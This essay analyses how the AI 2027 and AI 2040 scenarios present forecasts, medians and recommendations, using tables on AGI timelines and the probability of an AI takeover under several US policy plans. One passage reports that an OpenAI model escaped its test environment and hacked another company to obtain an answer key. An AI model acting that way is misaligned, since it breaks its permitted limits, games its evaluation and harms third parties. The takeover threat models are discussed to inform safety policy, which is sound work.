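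*AI 2040* is roughly that second good ending. Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that the slowdown ending forecasts what governments would do but presents a hopeful picture of the technical problem of making AI safe, while *AI 2040* presents a hopeful picture of governments and tries to forecast the technical progress.

### What "2027" meant

When Lifland wrote the first draft, the story's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2027, was also Kokotajlo's median forecast. In early 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of new forecasting work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Lifland's median was 2031 by publication.

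The team left the story in 2027, which was still roughly the most likely single year. Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* that the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that the team had done much of its computing power forecast early, so those numbers went almost directly into the scenario. The team finished its AGI timeline forecasts later, when moving the plot by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these mostly served to explain its reasoning.

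Alexander also described the scenario more usefully than its title did. He suggested treating it as "80th percentile fast", meaning that there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly, which is something a minister can plan with. But this description appeared in a blog post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", while the scenario's own explanation stayed in a footnote for more than seven months. Lifland told AXRP that the title had contributed to readers focusing on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn the date wasn't the team's median.

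Moving that explanation into the foreword in November 2025 did not prevent a much larger confusion soon afterwards. When the team released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its timeline for the end of the world. A typical headline, from the Irish Examiner, was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article said the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

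The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which names articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some of the articles had implied that the AI 2027 authors were once confident about 2027. Most had compared the old mode with the new model's result when every input is set to its median, which is a different kind of figure. Most had also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, although the model's website showed results from Lifland's inputs.

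A forecast calculated from median inputs can be far from the median outcome. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes one, two or nine years with equal probability. The median for each stage is two years, so a calculation with median inputs gives a total of four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations finish within four years. In the other five, at least one stage takes nine years, so the median total is ten. For the same reason, readers shouldn't subtract one median date from another to estimate the median time between two events. Lifland's medians for full coding automation and for AGI were about three years apart when he spoke to AXRP, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

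A fair comparison is between medians from the same person. The January post lists these back to 2018, some of which are shown here. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although the oldest entries use looser definitions.

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
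| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The year each considered most likely shifted less, and Lifland told AXRP it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both. The press had made the change look like a delay of about seven years.

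The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results first. A label right next to the graphs had identified the numbers as Lifland's, but journalists knew Kokotajlo's name and assumed the numbers were his.

Critics made similar mistakes. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. That is a defensible reading of a median forecast of around 2030. Marcus also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. The forecast does not support that claim, because Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to Lifland.

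The correction reached fewer people than the error. Nine months later, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. He had actually moved it from 2028 to December 2030, and by October he had been moving his forecasts earlier for most of the year.

### What the authors expect now

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland and colleagues published the forecasts below, all conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible.

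| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters give similar earliest plausible dates for an automated coder but very different latest ones. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that one arrives within four years, while Lifland gives a 10% chance that it takes more than forty. Their medians alone, whether combined or separate, would not have shown this disagreement.

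These forecasts were out of date after twelve weeks. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

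All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations place the superhuman researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. They call their attempt to explain why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

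The group's newest forecasts are closer to the original date in *AI 2027* than any others it has published since that story. They are also earlier than the 2030 date that *AI 2040* used in July for superintelligence without a deal. In February, however, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had measured progress at about 65% of the story's pace.

Readers have already begun to simplify the new forecast. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the 35–65% range correctly but then sums it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", even though a 35% chance means it probably won't happen. Tadepalli's main objection doesn't depend on this summary. He points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence about whether an AI that can do that research would quickly outdo experts in other fields, where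 data may be much harder to collect.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", and notes that the dates will be later if companies or governments act to slow things down. The November post calls for such action, beginning with an industry-wide pause. Its dates are therefore conditional on the world ignoring that advice and on nobody adopting a weaker slowdown for other reasons. A minister who quotes the dates in a briefing should include that condition.

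### What the first page should contain

Most of the information that readers of *AI 2027* needed was available somewhere, in a footnote, a supplement or a blog post. An author can fit the essentials into one paragraph on the first page, as in this invented example:

> On 1 March 2027, we forecast when a leading company would first have an AI that it would rather keep than its entire human research staff. The most likely single year is 2029, but we think this is as likely to happen after the end of 2032 as before. We give a 10% chance that it happens before mid-2028 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2055. These figures allow for the laws we expect governments to pass. If nobody deliberately slowed AI down, our median would be 2031. Rao's own median is 2030 and Lindqvist's is 2037. The story is set in 2029 because that is the most likely year. We give a 45% chance to events broadly like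 the first ending, 15% to events broadly like the second, and 40% to something else.

The milestone needs a definition because forecasters use the same words for different events. Mowshowitz lists several that people call "timelines", including the development of an AI with certain abilities, its first large effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These could be years apart. If an author changes the milestone between two editions of a forecast, they should state in the new edition what the old forecast would have been under the new definition.

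A forecast should state the mode and the median together, so that a journalist who copies one is likely to see the other. It should list each author's figure by name in a single sentence or table. Co-authors should write down their figures separately before discussing them, because discussion will bring the figures closer together and hide how much the co-authors disagreed.

Each ending's probability has to cover a broad kind of outcome, and an author should say what would count. "Events broadly like the first ending" might mean that an AI company loses control of its most capable system before 2035, whether or not anyone leaks a memo first. If an ending combines events that could occur separately, as the race ending combines takeover with extinction, each event needs its own probability. Two endings rarely cover every possibility, so the list should include "something else". Otherwise, readers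 will assume that the two probabilities add up to 100%, and will take a 45% chance of disaster to mean a 55% chance of the happy ending.

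## Marking where the recommended path departs from the forecast

A recommended path starts in the same world as the default forecast and departs from it when somebody makes a choice that the author doesn't expect. If the author marks that choice, readers can see that the events before it are forecasts and the events after it depend on it. *AI 2040* has one obvious fork of this kind and several others that a reader could easily mistake for predictions.

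### The structure of *AI 2040*

In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI jointly. As Alexander summarises it on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Each government can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. AI companies have to make their research public, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. From the early 2030s the two countries together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and put vast numbers of such AIs to work on curing diseases, doing most office jobs and making more advanced AI safe. Every American receives a growing citizen's dividend. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs share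 their aims, governments give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The story visibly forks at the 2028 presidential election, where the candidates argue over five plans. Plan A is the deal with China. In Zvi's summary of the others, America sabotages rival projects to gain time (Plan B), uses up its lead by proceeding cautiously (Plan C), keeps racing (Plan D), or helps shut down AI development (Plan S). Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story does not make clear who wins, and that the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on.

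On its front page, *AI 2040* recommends putting Plan A into effect and calls the later events predictions, conditional on the plan. It is less clear about what the condition includes. It also says that in this story Plan A is "implemented successfully, albeit imperfectly". Alexander goes further, saying that America makes only good choices throughout, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

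A forecast that assumes only that a president signs a deal is different from one that also assumes America chooses well for eleven years. After 2029, the story's ending depends on at least four more good American decisions: to raise the ceiling no faster than is safe, to hold it in the mid-2030s when companies could earn more by continuing, to share the new wealth, and to hand over final control at the right moment. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A minister who took the ending as the expected result of a treaty would then be treating a 41% chance as a near certainty.

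The authors' own estimates also suggest caution. According to Friedman, they give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, whereas in the main story it holds until the handover.

### What Ngo and Krier objected to

Richard Ngo helped the team criticise and improve Plan A as they wrote it, then published a critique of its framing, "Selective Optimism". By Zvi's account, Ngo describes Plan A as an optimistic forecast and objects that this makes it hard to tell which parts people should aim for and which parts the team included for realism. Zvi thinks the description is correct, and says many people reported the same difficulty.

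A selectively optimistic story is harder to use than one that is optimistic about everything, because readers can't discount all of it. When they reach an unwelcome detail, they have to guess whether the authors want it, expect it, or couldn't find a way around it.

The pace of the handover to AIs is a good example. Ngo's main disagreement with the plan is that he would prefer a slower handover, and Zvi says the authors would too. Alexander gives several reasons for haste. Arms control treaties tend to break down within a few decades at most, and a secret project using hidden chips could reach dangerous AI in somewhat over ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people could eventually train such an AI on an ordinary university's hardware. By his account, the authors recommend the fast pace reluctantly, because of what they forecast about treaties and hidden chips. But a reader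 of the story could just as well conclude that they like the pace, or that the plot had to end somewhere.

Ngo also disputes the emphasis on a race with China, because he expects other disruptions, and he advised removing the dates. Larsen replied that people now think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington, and that a scenario has to acknowledge this. That may be sound advice about an audience, but readers can learn about the future only from details included because the authors expect them, not from details included because officials would otherwise dismiss the story.

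In response to the main objection, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the story from the realistic ones. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it wrote "Plan A Assumptions" partly to clear up this kind of confusion. The site lists that document among more than a dozen supplements, under the analysis of the plan's policies, so someone who reads only the story may never open it.

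Krier complains that scenarios in general "blur the descriptive, predictive, and normative statements into one big story". The authors mostly concede this and wish they "could have done better here", though they consider it an inherent difficulty of the format.

The same exchange contains a small example of the blurring. *AI 2040* says that no central planner has the authority to regulate AI worldwide. Krier read this as a complaint, and so as a sign that the authors would like such a planner. They reply that they were noting a constraint on the plan, and that he quoted them out of context. They may well be right about the context, but a policy document is likely to be quoted out of context, and Krier, a former government adviser, is close to the reader they had in mind.

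Zvi doubts that the problem has a good solution. He argues that a story has to follow one path out of many, and that the alternative, to stop telling stories, would be far worse. An author who has to follow one path can still record why each part of it is there.

### A procedure for the author

Authors can separate recommendations from predictions most easily while drafting, when they still remember their reasons. They can start by listing decision points, where a particular person or body has the power to choose and the author expects one choice but recommends another. "The president offers China a deal" qualifies. "Researchers learn how to make AI safe" doesn't, because researchers can't choose whether their work succeeds. The decision there would be whether to fund the research, or whether to wait for its results.

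The list should include only the actors the recommendation is addressed to. If a plan is advice to the American government, only the American government may behave better than the author expects. Alexander's description of *AI 2040* follows this rule, which is a good one because it prevents an author from fixing a flaw in the plan by assuming that another country will be more generous than expected.

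Between decision points, the author writes their best guess of what would happen next, given the story so far, including setbacks about as often as they would really occur. Sometimes the best guess after a good decision is a bad outcome. The author can then show the bad outcome, change the plan, or add another decision point and admit that the plan needs one more thing to go right.

In *AI 2027*, readers can miss the second departure from the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending "starting from roughly the same premises" as the race ending. Readers can see the two endings split at the committee's vote, but the scenario does not branch again where the slowdown ending needs good luck.

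An author may also assume something worse than the best guess. According to Alexander, when the *AI 2040* team worked out how long the deal would be safe, they assumed that China had cheated as much as it could, by hiding 1.5% of its computing power and using it to train the most dangerous military AI it could make. This is a sensible way to test a treaty, but it isn't a prediction that China will cheat that much. Such worst-case assumptions should go on the list too.

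Next, the author tags each important claim as a default forecast, a recommendation, a conditional forecast or a story choice. Three questions settle most cases:

- Would the author admit to a mistake if this didn't happen? If so, it is a default forecast when it comes before the first departure, and usually a conditional forecast when it comes after.
- Would the author urge somebody to do it? If so, it is a recommendation.
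- Could the author replace it without changing what any reader ought to believe or do? If so, it is a story choice.

A sentence that can be read as both a forecast and a recommendation usually contains two claims, and the author should split it. It helps to have someone who didn't write the scenario tag twenty of its sentences as one or the other without seeing the author's tags, because any disagreement shows where the text is misleading.

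Tags also make criticism easier to sort. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates objections that the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals from objections that it would destroy things the critic cares about. The authors can answer the first kind with evidence, because it concerns their conditional forecasts. The second kind concerns the recommendation, and may remain even if every forecast is correct.

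Finally, the author publishes a table of departures. For the visible fork in *AI 2040*, an entry might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to offer China a joint limit on AI development |
| Who decides, and when | The US president, 2029 |
| What the authors expect | No such deal |
| What the story shows | An offer, which China accepts |
| Does the plan survive without it? | No |
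| Last revised | 9 July 2026 |

The question about survival matters because readers tend to treat every departure as equally necessary. In a comment that Zvi quotes, co-author Ryan Greenblatt said that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot on their own. Alexander says that bringing other countries into the deal isn't strictly necessary, and calls it a nice gesture for a utopian scenario. A finance ministry would want to know both points when deciding what to pay for.

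Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, says his first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He says he took this to mean the plan was unrealistic, when the better conclusion was that the problem is hard and this is the best plan available. A table showing where the plan departs from the forecast would have let him count those things and see which ones someone could choose to do.

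The table should include the date of revision because the best guess can change quickly. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that racing ahead was what the AI companies had said they would do "up until recently". Since publication, about 1,000 employees in the industry had signed a petition asking for governments to have the ability to slow AI development, and by his account OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. The scenario itself may also change. In its guide to the scenario, the company Timewell found corrections and updated supplements in the scenario's changelog as late as 23 September 2026, and it advises anyone who quotes the scenario's numbers to note the version.

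Authors with more time could write the default as its own short story. The competing scenarios Larsen wants would include both predictive and prescriptive ones. If two of them shared a starting point, readers could compare the expected and recommended choices year by year.

### Ten claims from *AI 2040*

The table below applies the tags to ten claims. The tags are inferred from what the authors and Alexander have said in public, and the team might dispute some of them.

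| Claim in the story | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI dominates the 2028 presidential election | Default forecast | It comes before any departure, and the authors argue for it from trends in AI spending |
| Congress passes only minor AI laws before the deal with China | Default forecast, now in doubt | Kokotajlo thinks more domestic regulation would be realistic |
| The president offers China a deal in 2029 | Recommendation | This is the visible fork |
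| China accepts | Conditional forecast | China is supposed to act on its own interests |
| Inspectors trace 98.5% of existing AI chips | Conditional forecast | The authors estimate it from customer records and the size of data centres |
| Governments put a heavy tax on AI persuasion | Recommendation, weakly held | The authors say they don't love this solution |
| The two countries hold AI at the level of top human geniuses from the mid-2030s | Recommendation | Both governments have to keep choosing it for years |
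| The citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035 | Conditional forecast | Paying a dividend is recommended, but the amount depends on growth |
| By about 2040, AIs are safe enough to control nuclear weapons | Conditional forecast | The recommendation is to hand over control only if this is true |
| An intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover | Story choice, in part | Alexander says the timing serves the narrative |

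Tagging could have prevented the problem with the second claim. The minor laws are an AI Transparency Act in 2027 and some other modest reforms. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret this order of events. He thinks domestic rules may be easier to pass than a deal, because people want them whatever China does. He considers it politically unrealistic for America to wait for China to act, though those hostile to China will say it must.

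Without a tag, a reader can take the order of events as a forecast that Congress will do little, as advice to settle with China before legislating, or as a way to reach the interesting part of the story sooner. Reading it as advice would do the most harm, because a senator who followed it would hold back the laws that Kokotajlo now thinks would make a deal more likely. If the team had been required to label that part of the story, somebody would probably have questioned the label "default forecast" by asking whether they really expected Congress to do so little, and Kokotajlo would have seen at once what was wrong with calling it a "recommendation".

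The persuasion tax shows why some tags should indicate how strongly the authors support a recommendation. When Krier ridiculed the tax, the authors replied that they "actually don't love" their own proposal in this area, and that finding a better version was among their top suggestions for further work. Yet in the story, governments impose the tax as firmly as they inspect the data centres, which are central to the plan. A two-word margin note marking the authors' weak support for the tax would have helped Krier decide where to direct his effort.

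The dividend falls within the years that the front page presents as predicted effects, and the authors told Krier that they had explained at length why they predict explosive growth. But Alexander calls the middle of the story a "pleasant fantasy" and recommends the sections on 2033 to 2037 to anyone who wants more of the same. He was giving his own opinion, and he plainly takes the growth figures seriously, since he sends doubters to the supplement on economics. Still, a treasury official can't use a number that is described as both a forecast and a fantasy.

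Labelling the dividend as a conditional forecast lets readers dispute its size and then ask whether the plan still makes sense with a smaller one. Krier thinks the economic model moves much too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that can legally and reliably replace almost all labour. If he is right, the dividend shrinks. Zvi finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. Alexander is less sure the plan would matter in that case. It appeals to him because the surplus would be large enough to satisfy everyone, and he says that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

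The last claim should be split into a recommendation (start only when the AIs can show that it is safe) and a date that the authors picked because the story needed an ending. Alexander's remark about narrative flow explains the date, but he also says what he would recommend. He thinks the dangers of going slowly have mostly passed by then, so if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure of having solved everything, people should give them until 2100. A reader who copied the story would hurry when he advises waiting, so the claim as it stands has too much influence on what people should do to be tagged as a story choice. The date would be harmless if the recommendation appeared next to it.

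### How unmarked optimism gets in

An author's hopes do little harm when they are labelled as recommendations, but they can mislead when they appear in the parts that readers take as forecasts. In *AI 2040*, this is most likely to happen in the assumptions about how voters and rivals will behave and whether technical research will succeed.

AIs with the abilities of human geniuses might make it possible to solve most social problems, but Alexander himself asks what would provide the political will. What he calls the authors' "excuse" is that AI forecasters and similar advisers will help voters, politicians and the media see which policies would go well. This answers a political question with a claim about technology. Even if the advisers are as accurate as the authors hope, voters have to believe them and prefer the policy that works to the one that favours their own side. The story should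 either list this as an assumption in its table or argue that it is likely. The advisers also belong to the 2030s, so they can't explain why voters and a president choose so well in 2028 and 2029.

Voters outside America ought to be an easier case, because by Alexander's rule they get no extra wisdom. The story's claim that Canadians would let China build data centres in their country is therefore a forecast, and Kyle Corbitt's doubts about it are fair criticism. Zvi answered that he didn't see this as an especially hard part of the problem, provided the economics worked out. That is the right kind of answer, because nobody can defend the claim by calling the scenario aspirational.

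Optimism about rivals tends to come from assuming that a government will recognise its own interests. The authors argue that China would sign because the present course is terrible for it, since it is behind in the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. They expect China "to wake up to this reality" as AI gets more capable and America stays ahead. A cautious forecaster would estimate the probability that China has this interest separately from the probability that it acts on it. China's leaders might see the same facts and try harder to catch up, or might believe that an American offer was a trick.

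A less conspicuous example is what happens inside China after the deal. Krier quotes the scenario's claim that the public in both countries can see what regulators are doing and why, and asks whether the authors know how the Chinese state works. If non-Americans behave naturally in the scenario, this claim has to be a forecast that the Chinese government would explain its regulatory decisions to its own citizens for a decade. Perhaps the deal would give it strong reasons to. In their reply, the authors defend China's motive for signing but don't address this point. They may regard open regulation as part of what they recommend, to China as well as to America. In that case the plan depends on both governments acting unexpectedly well, and its table of departures should include China.

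Optimism is hardest to spot in technology, because a technical success reads like an ordinary fact about the future. If *AI 2040* is hopeful only about governments, as Lifland agreed, the research results in its scenario should be no better than its authors expect. Some of these results are defended the way a forecast should be. A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether a secret project might escape the limits on chips by finding a radically better, more brainlike design for AI. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading systems use have been rare, and that the worry would be greater if Plan A increased the effort going into finding them. That argument is open to dispute, but it rests on a base rate rather than on anybody's wishes.

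The safety research is harder to read as a forecast. In the story, AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, and by 2040 people trust AIs with nuclear weapons. Alexander qualifies his description heavily. The team "speculates" about the date, today's methods "might" mostly work on the AIs of the 2030s, and the mathematical proof of safety belongs to a "best-case scenario". Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who work with AIs on the problem to converge on wrong answers. If success here is only what the authors hope for, the front page's statement that later effects are predictions doesn't cover it, and the research may succeed only because the story shows a plan "implemented successfully".

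This matters more than the size of the dividend because the next step is to give AIs the final say over weapons. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan's cautious decade keeps the whole process reversible, but this handover would be much harder to undo. An author who isn't confident the research will succeed should put a decision point just before the handover and write both branches. Governments go ahead if the evidence of safety is good, and if it is poor they have to choose between waiting while the treaty ages and stopping altogether. Soares can imagine a competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning signs and switching from Plan A to the shutdown in Plan S. The story would then no longer depend on the research succeeding on schedule, and a government reading it would learn what the authors recommend if the research fails.

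## Estimating the probability of a recommended path and deciding whether to recommend it anyway

A government considering a plan will want to know how likely governments are to adopt it and how much good it would do. A single "chance of success" merges three estimates: the probability that governments adopt the plan, the chance of a good outcome if they do, and the chance of a good outcome if they don't. A plan that is unlikely to be adopted can still deserve support if adopting it would raise the chance of a good outcome enough.

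### Three estimates for Plan A

Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. The chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids total catastrophe is therefore about 4% to 17% (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85).

The world might also avoid catastrophe without Plan A, so the overall risk depends on the third estimate too. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies keep racing. That isn't an exact figure, and a world without Plan A need not be a race. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe without the plan is 60%. Then:

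overall risk = P(adoption) × risk with the plan + P(no adoption) × risk without it

| Adoption probability | Calculation | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 60% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 60% | 51.0% |

Even at the top of the team's range, the overall risk is much closer to the figure without the plan than to the figure with it. Someone who heard only that Kokotajlo sees a 15% risk would think he was fairly calm, but his all-things-considered view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". Figures without conditions spread easily. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A lawmaker can do little with such a figure without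 knowing which policies it assumes.

An author also has to define a good outcome. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend), but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. Readers can therefore find failure rates of 15%, 28% and 58% for the same plan. Much of the difference comes from different definitions of failure rather than disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland.

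### How the five plans compare

Lifland's figures come from a supplement that compares Plan A with its alternatives, assuming that America begins attempting each in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these figures alongside five of the authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. The supplement splits Plan C into C+, a slowdown required by domestic law, and C, a slowdown chosen by the leading company.

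| Plan | What America does | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | Lets the leading company use up part of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
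| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | Counted under "other" | No estimate | No estimate |

Plan A's range is lower here than the one Rodriguez and Cox report, perhaps because theirs includes anything similar to Plan A. A reader can't compare two adoption probabilities without knowing what counts as adoption for each.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise outcome figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Much of Plan A's advantage is the extra time it provides. He expects the period between the first automated coder and an AI capable of taking over to last about six years under Plan A and about one year under Plan D.

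The authors nearly agree about how safe Plan A would be. Hamamoto reports that their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Kokotajlo must therefore think that Plan A improves on racing by at least 60 percentage points, while Greenblatt can think it does so by at most 26. Both support Plan A, but Kokotajlo expects at least twice as much benefit from it. Critics who attack the details of the treaty are disputing the Plan A estimate, on which the authors already nearly agree, but the size of the benefit depends much more on how dangerous the race is.

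### What changed in July 2026

Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that Plan A would be adopted from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August. The earlier 15% was already at the top of the authors' range.

Frazier linked the revision to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. That same month, AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back work with other countries on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan (2026) covered the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for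 a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter was very encouraging, and summed up the companies' favourable response as "How about not plan D?" Neither he nor Frazier credited the letter with the whole revision. The letter is weaker evidence for Plan A than for a general retreat from racing, because its signatories asked for the means to slow down without asking anyone to use them yet. Those means would work for a shutdown or a purely American slowdown as well as for a deal with China.

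The revised numbers fit that reading. Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained three, so at least seven went to other outcomes. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 75% for Plan D, 55% for Plan C+ and 28% for Plan A. If all seven points went to Plan C+, the three points that moved to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 3% × 47, or 1.4 percentage points, and the seven that moved to C+ would lower it by 7% × 20, also 1.4 points. This calculation combines two people's estimates, and the destination of the seven points is a guess. But it shows how an author who tracks only the probability of the recommended plan can miss half of the reduction in risk.

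### Worlds that adopt a plan are different already

In the illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 15% with the plan and 60% without it, but the plan itself probably accounts for only part of that 45-point difference. A world in which Washington and Beijing agree to inspect each other's data centres probably also has more frightened leaders and more cooperative companies than one in which they refuse, and these would make it safer even without the treaty.

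Suppose there are two kinds of world, alarmed and complacent (all the numbers are invented):

| | Alarmed | Complacent |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the world is to be of this kind | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that it adopts the plan | 40% | 2.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the plan | 10% | 35% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the plan | 34% | 64% |
| Risk that the plan removes | 24 points | 29 points |

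Overall adoption is 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2.5%, or 10%. Four in five of the worlds that adopt the plan are alarmed, so the average risk among adopting worlds is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%. The worlds that don't adopt it are mostly complacent and have an average risk of 60%. These figures match the earlier illustration, but the plan removes at most 29 points of risk in either kind of world. The rest of the apparent 45-point benefit comes from comparing alarmed worlds with complacent ones.

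The comparison can also be biased against the plan. If governments sign a treaty only after a disaster has shown that AI is harder to control than anyone thought, the worlds that adopt the plan are unusually dangerous, and comparing them with other worlds makes the plan look worse than it is. The same problem arises in medicine when the sickest patients get the strongest drug, which can make the drug look less effective than it is.

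A conditional forecast can therefore estimate either how risky the world would be if we learned that governments had adopted the plan, or how risky it would be if someone made them adopt it and changed nothing else. A recommendation needs the second estimate, which is causal. An author can approximate it by imagining that the leaders, companies and AI systems are the same up to the decision, and that a coin toss then settles whether the plan goes ahead. Lifland's assumption that America attempts each plan from early 2029 is close to this, though readers may still picture a wiser president attempting Plan A than Plan D.

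Considering different kinds of world separately also shows where a plan can make a difference. Zvi agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if AI is hard enough to align that the world needs the plan, but easy enough that the plan can succeed before the deal breaks down. If alignment is easy, the world would be fine without the plan, and if it is close to impossible, the ten extra years would be wasted. Someone who gives those two cases 35% and 45% has 20% left for the middle, so the plan can reduce risk by at most 20 percentage points. That person might agree with everything *AI 2040* says about inspections and chips and still conclude that the plan would do less than its authors hope.

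### The trouble with multiplying steps

An author might estimate the adoption probability by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying the chances. In the best-known calculation of this type in AI forecasting, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of the necessary steps and got a result below 1%.

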